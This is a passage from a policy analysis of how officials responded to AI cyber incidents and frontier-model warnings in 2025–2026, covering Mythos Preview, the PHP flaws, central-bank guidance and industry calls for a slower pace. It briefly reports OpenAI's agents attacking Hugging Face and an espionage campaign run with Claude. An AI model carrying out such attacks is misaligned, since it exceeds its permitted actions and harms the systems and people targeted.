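Some of the concern also spread from one official body to another. In May, 35 members of the House of Representatives asked the national cyber director to prepare for a surge in flaws discovered by AI, according to *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, published by Congressman Latta's office. The letter's footnotes cite the Bessent and Powell meeting and a new financial task force in Japan. Treating the Treasury, Japan and the House members as three separate confirmations would therefore count much of the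 same evidence three times.

### The agent incidents and the laws that came first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, so the attack can't have caused the AI laws that Illinois and New York had already adopted. Illinois signed its AI audit law on 6 July. New York had finalised its RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, by April, although it takes effect only in January 2027. Both states were acting on earlier evidence or on what they expected AI to do.

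The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to the September Axios report *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. A commission official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, which made it look like a response to the summer's incidents. The Hugging Face incident could still have changed what investigators asked about.

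Congress provides clearer examples. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Senator Maria Cantwell cited it when she said that federal agencies should lead the testing of frontier models, according to EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and the breach. Cantwell's remarks are weaker evidence of a change of mind than Hawley's inquiry, because a witness at the hearing where she spoke praised her longstanding work on the subject.

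An earlier incident, the espionage campaign that used Claude, had prompted a similar reaction. In December 2025 Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the national cyber director about it and asked how the government was responding. Here too, the developer, Anthropic, was the main source of the evidence. MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets* quotes the senators repeating Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work AI did.

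### Calls for a slower pace from inside the industry

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in the letter "Pacing the Frontier".

Both are testimony from people who can see unpublished results. Amodei writes that AI systems are starting to help improve their successors across the industry, and he is in a better position to know than most officials. But he also has commercial interests, and a coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.

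Amodei's promise to admit evaluators is more credible than his general warning because his own company must bear some of the burden. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. The disagreement suggests that not every large developer expects to gain from a slower pace.

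The employees have different interests. They may risk their careers by criticising an employer, which makes their warning more believable. But they may also own shares in the company, and the people who sign such a letter are probably more worried than their colleagues. Their accounts of what they have seen at work deserve more weight than their predictions about humanity, and evaluators with access to the same systems could check those accounts.

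OpenAI went further on 9 September and called for mandatory national rules. A company might sincerely want such rules and also prefer them to a different law in every state.

The effect of these appeals on governments is hard to trace. President Trump rejected guardrails within two days of Amodei's essay, then signed a voluntary accord with six companies at the end of the month. The appeals could have influenced the accord, but the Hugging Face attack and the companies' own pauses in training also happened between the essay and the accord.

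### The software flaws and the senators' letter

Details of the PHP flaws leaked on 20 October 2026. On 18 November Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds cited the flaws in a letter to Jay Clayton. They asked for faster use of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for AI agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026).

The senators were already concerned before the flaws gave them a good example. Cantwell had called for federal testing in July, and both senators had written to Clayton in October to ask for a national strategy on AI safety and cyber defence. Rounds also belonged to the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose cybersecurity panel held a hearing on AI in March 2025 (*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025).

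The letter came days after that month's American outages, which may have affected its timing or at least its publicity. The PHP flaws are much better evidence for the senators' argument than the outages, because AI is known to have played a part in finding the flaws.

These are the main causal claims from all four cases:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The extinction statement helped Sunak argue for action | Documented, as he quoted it |
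| The statement led him to call the Bletchley summit | Inferred from timing, though his interest began earlier |
| Mythos Preview led financial authorities to act on AI and cyber risk | Documented, as officials named it |
| The July incidents strengthened Bailey's August warning | Inferred from timing |
| The Hugging Face attack led to Hawley's inquiry | Documented, as the attack is its subject |
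| The attack led to the Illinois law | Ruled out, as the law came first |
| OpenAI's disclosure started the federal trade inquiry | Contradicted by reporting on when the inquiry began |
| The PHP flaws influenced the senators' November letter | Documented as one reason, but they had already written in October |

### Other reasons for concern to grow

Growing dependence on AI, rather than any single incident, explains some of the official attention. On 15 October the FSB published final guidance for financial institutions, with stronger advice on AI agents than its earlier draft. According to UA.News' *FSB strengthens agentic AI oversight recommendations*, the stated reasons were comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks of agents and ways to control them. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic workers"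 and warned instead that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The summer's incidents are consistent with that warning, but the stated reasons would be enough to justify it.

Financial authorities are also worried about AI companies' debt, a concern that would remain even if every AI model were safe. In November the FSB warned that this rapidly growing debt could become hard to repay if revenues or valuations disappointed, and it made AI a priority for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026).

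Governments have also created institutions whose job is to look for AI risks. AISI runs tests and pays for a project that collects reports of misbehaviour, so it would find more problems even if the number of problems stayed the same. A new office can also attract warnings. Trump appointed Clayton on 4 October, and Cantwell and Rounds had written to him twice by 18 November. But new institutions can't explain most of the response to Mythos Preview, because central banks and finance ministries are old and had planned to work on other problems that April.

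Media attention also played a part. The week before Bessent and Powell met the banks, Fortune had reported on a draft of Anthropic's announcement, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell. American officials already knew about the model from discussions with Anthropic, but legislators relied more on public reporting. A June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites the New York Times, Reuters and Anthropic's own announcements in its footnotes.

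The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the two sides were in court, so American officials are unlikely to have raised the alarm as a favour to the company. TAG24's *Powell and Bessent scramble to meet with top US bank chiefs* adds that in February the White House had ordered an end to all contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic's influence came from controlling the evidence, since it decided who could test the model and made the main claims about the model's abilities. The banks had influence too, and *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that threats to the systems that move money between banks helped draw Bessent into the subject.

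Rivalry with China shaped how officials responded. Bessent spoke of both security and keeping America's lead. In an August letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), several senators asked for a public framework for frontier AI, partly for national security and partly to preserve American leadership. A government competing with other countries may want to keep dangerous models from its rivals, but it also has a reason to avoid slowing its own developers.

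### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 letters worried that talk of extinction would distract from present harms such as biased decisions and false information. If they were right, some of the growth in official concern might have replaced attention to other problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and they remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

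This is good evidence against the claim that public worry is a fixed quantity. It is less informative about governments, because ministers have limited time and an agency that hires ten people to study loss of control can't spend the same salaries on investigating fraud. There is little sign that work on loss of control has displaced other work on a large scale in the US government, since the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention security weaknesses in AI far more often than AI escaping human control. A particular agency could still have been distracted.

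### Why the same evidence did not always lead to rules

On 7 July 2026 three central banks responded differently to much the same evidence. The ECB told euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for defending against AI-enabled attacks. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said his bank's approach was "not about issuing edicts". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favoured lighter oversight of lower-risk uses of AI, according to Channel NewsAsia's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*.

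The ECB made the strictest demand, possibly in part because euro-area banks had no access to Mythos Preview, while several large American banks had already spent three months using it to look for their own weaknesses. The ECB hasn't given this reason; it is an inference.

Even the ECB's demand was mild in some ways. It covered 110 banks, but InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB planned no penalties for banks that failed to comply. The ECB also postponed another questionnaire to give banks time. Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) explains that the ECB thought AI made existing risks faster and larger but did not create entirely new kinds. Given that view, a supervisor can reasonably enforce existing rules more strictly before writing new ones.

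British authorities reasoned similarly. In a joint statement in May, the FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms), the Bank of England and the Treasury called frontier AI a "step-change" in capability, but said they did not intend to introduce new expectations because firms already had to prepare for serious disruption. The absence of a new rule therefore makes the British response look more relaxed than it was.

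The US government mostly chose access controls and voluntary cooperation. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Axios had reported in May that internal disagreements had delayed action (*Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats*, 2026).

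That month's other decisions show that greater concern doesn't always lead to more public oversight. The government restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and more than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked it to lift the restrictions, according to Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). The *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Budd's office, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was also reining in its AI-testing unit as security concerns grew. Restricting a dangerous model to keep it from attackers makes sense, but it can also keep defenders and outside researchers from using it.

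Officials must also consider the harm from using too little AI. The FSB's October guidance names weaker defences against cyberattacks as one risk of not adopting AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) describes AI as both a driver of banks' competitiveness and a possible threat to financial stability, and supports streamlined regulation. The EU delayed its infrastructure rules for more practical reasons.

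Bailey said in April that rules written too early may miss the target or distort the technology's development, but that "things can get out of control" if officials act too late. Mythos Preview convinced many officials that the danger was closer, but it did not show which rules would reduce that danger. If all three central banks published how quickly their banks installed urgent fixes before and after July 2026, outsiders could begin to see whether the ECB's deadline worked better than encouragement.
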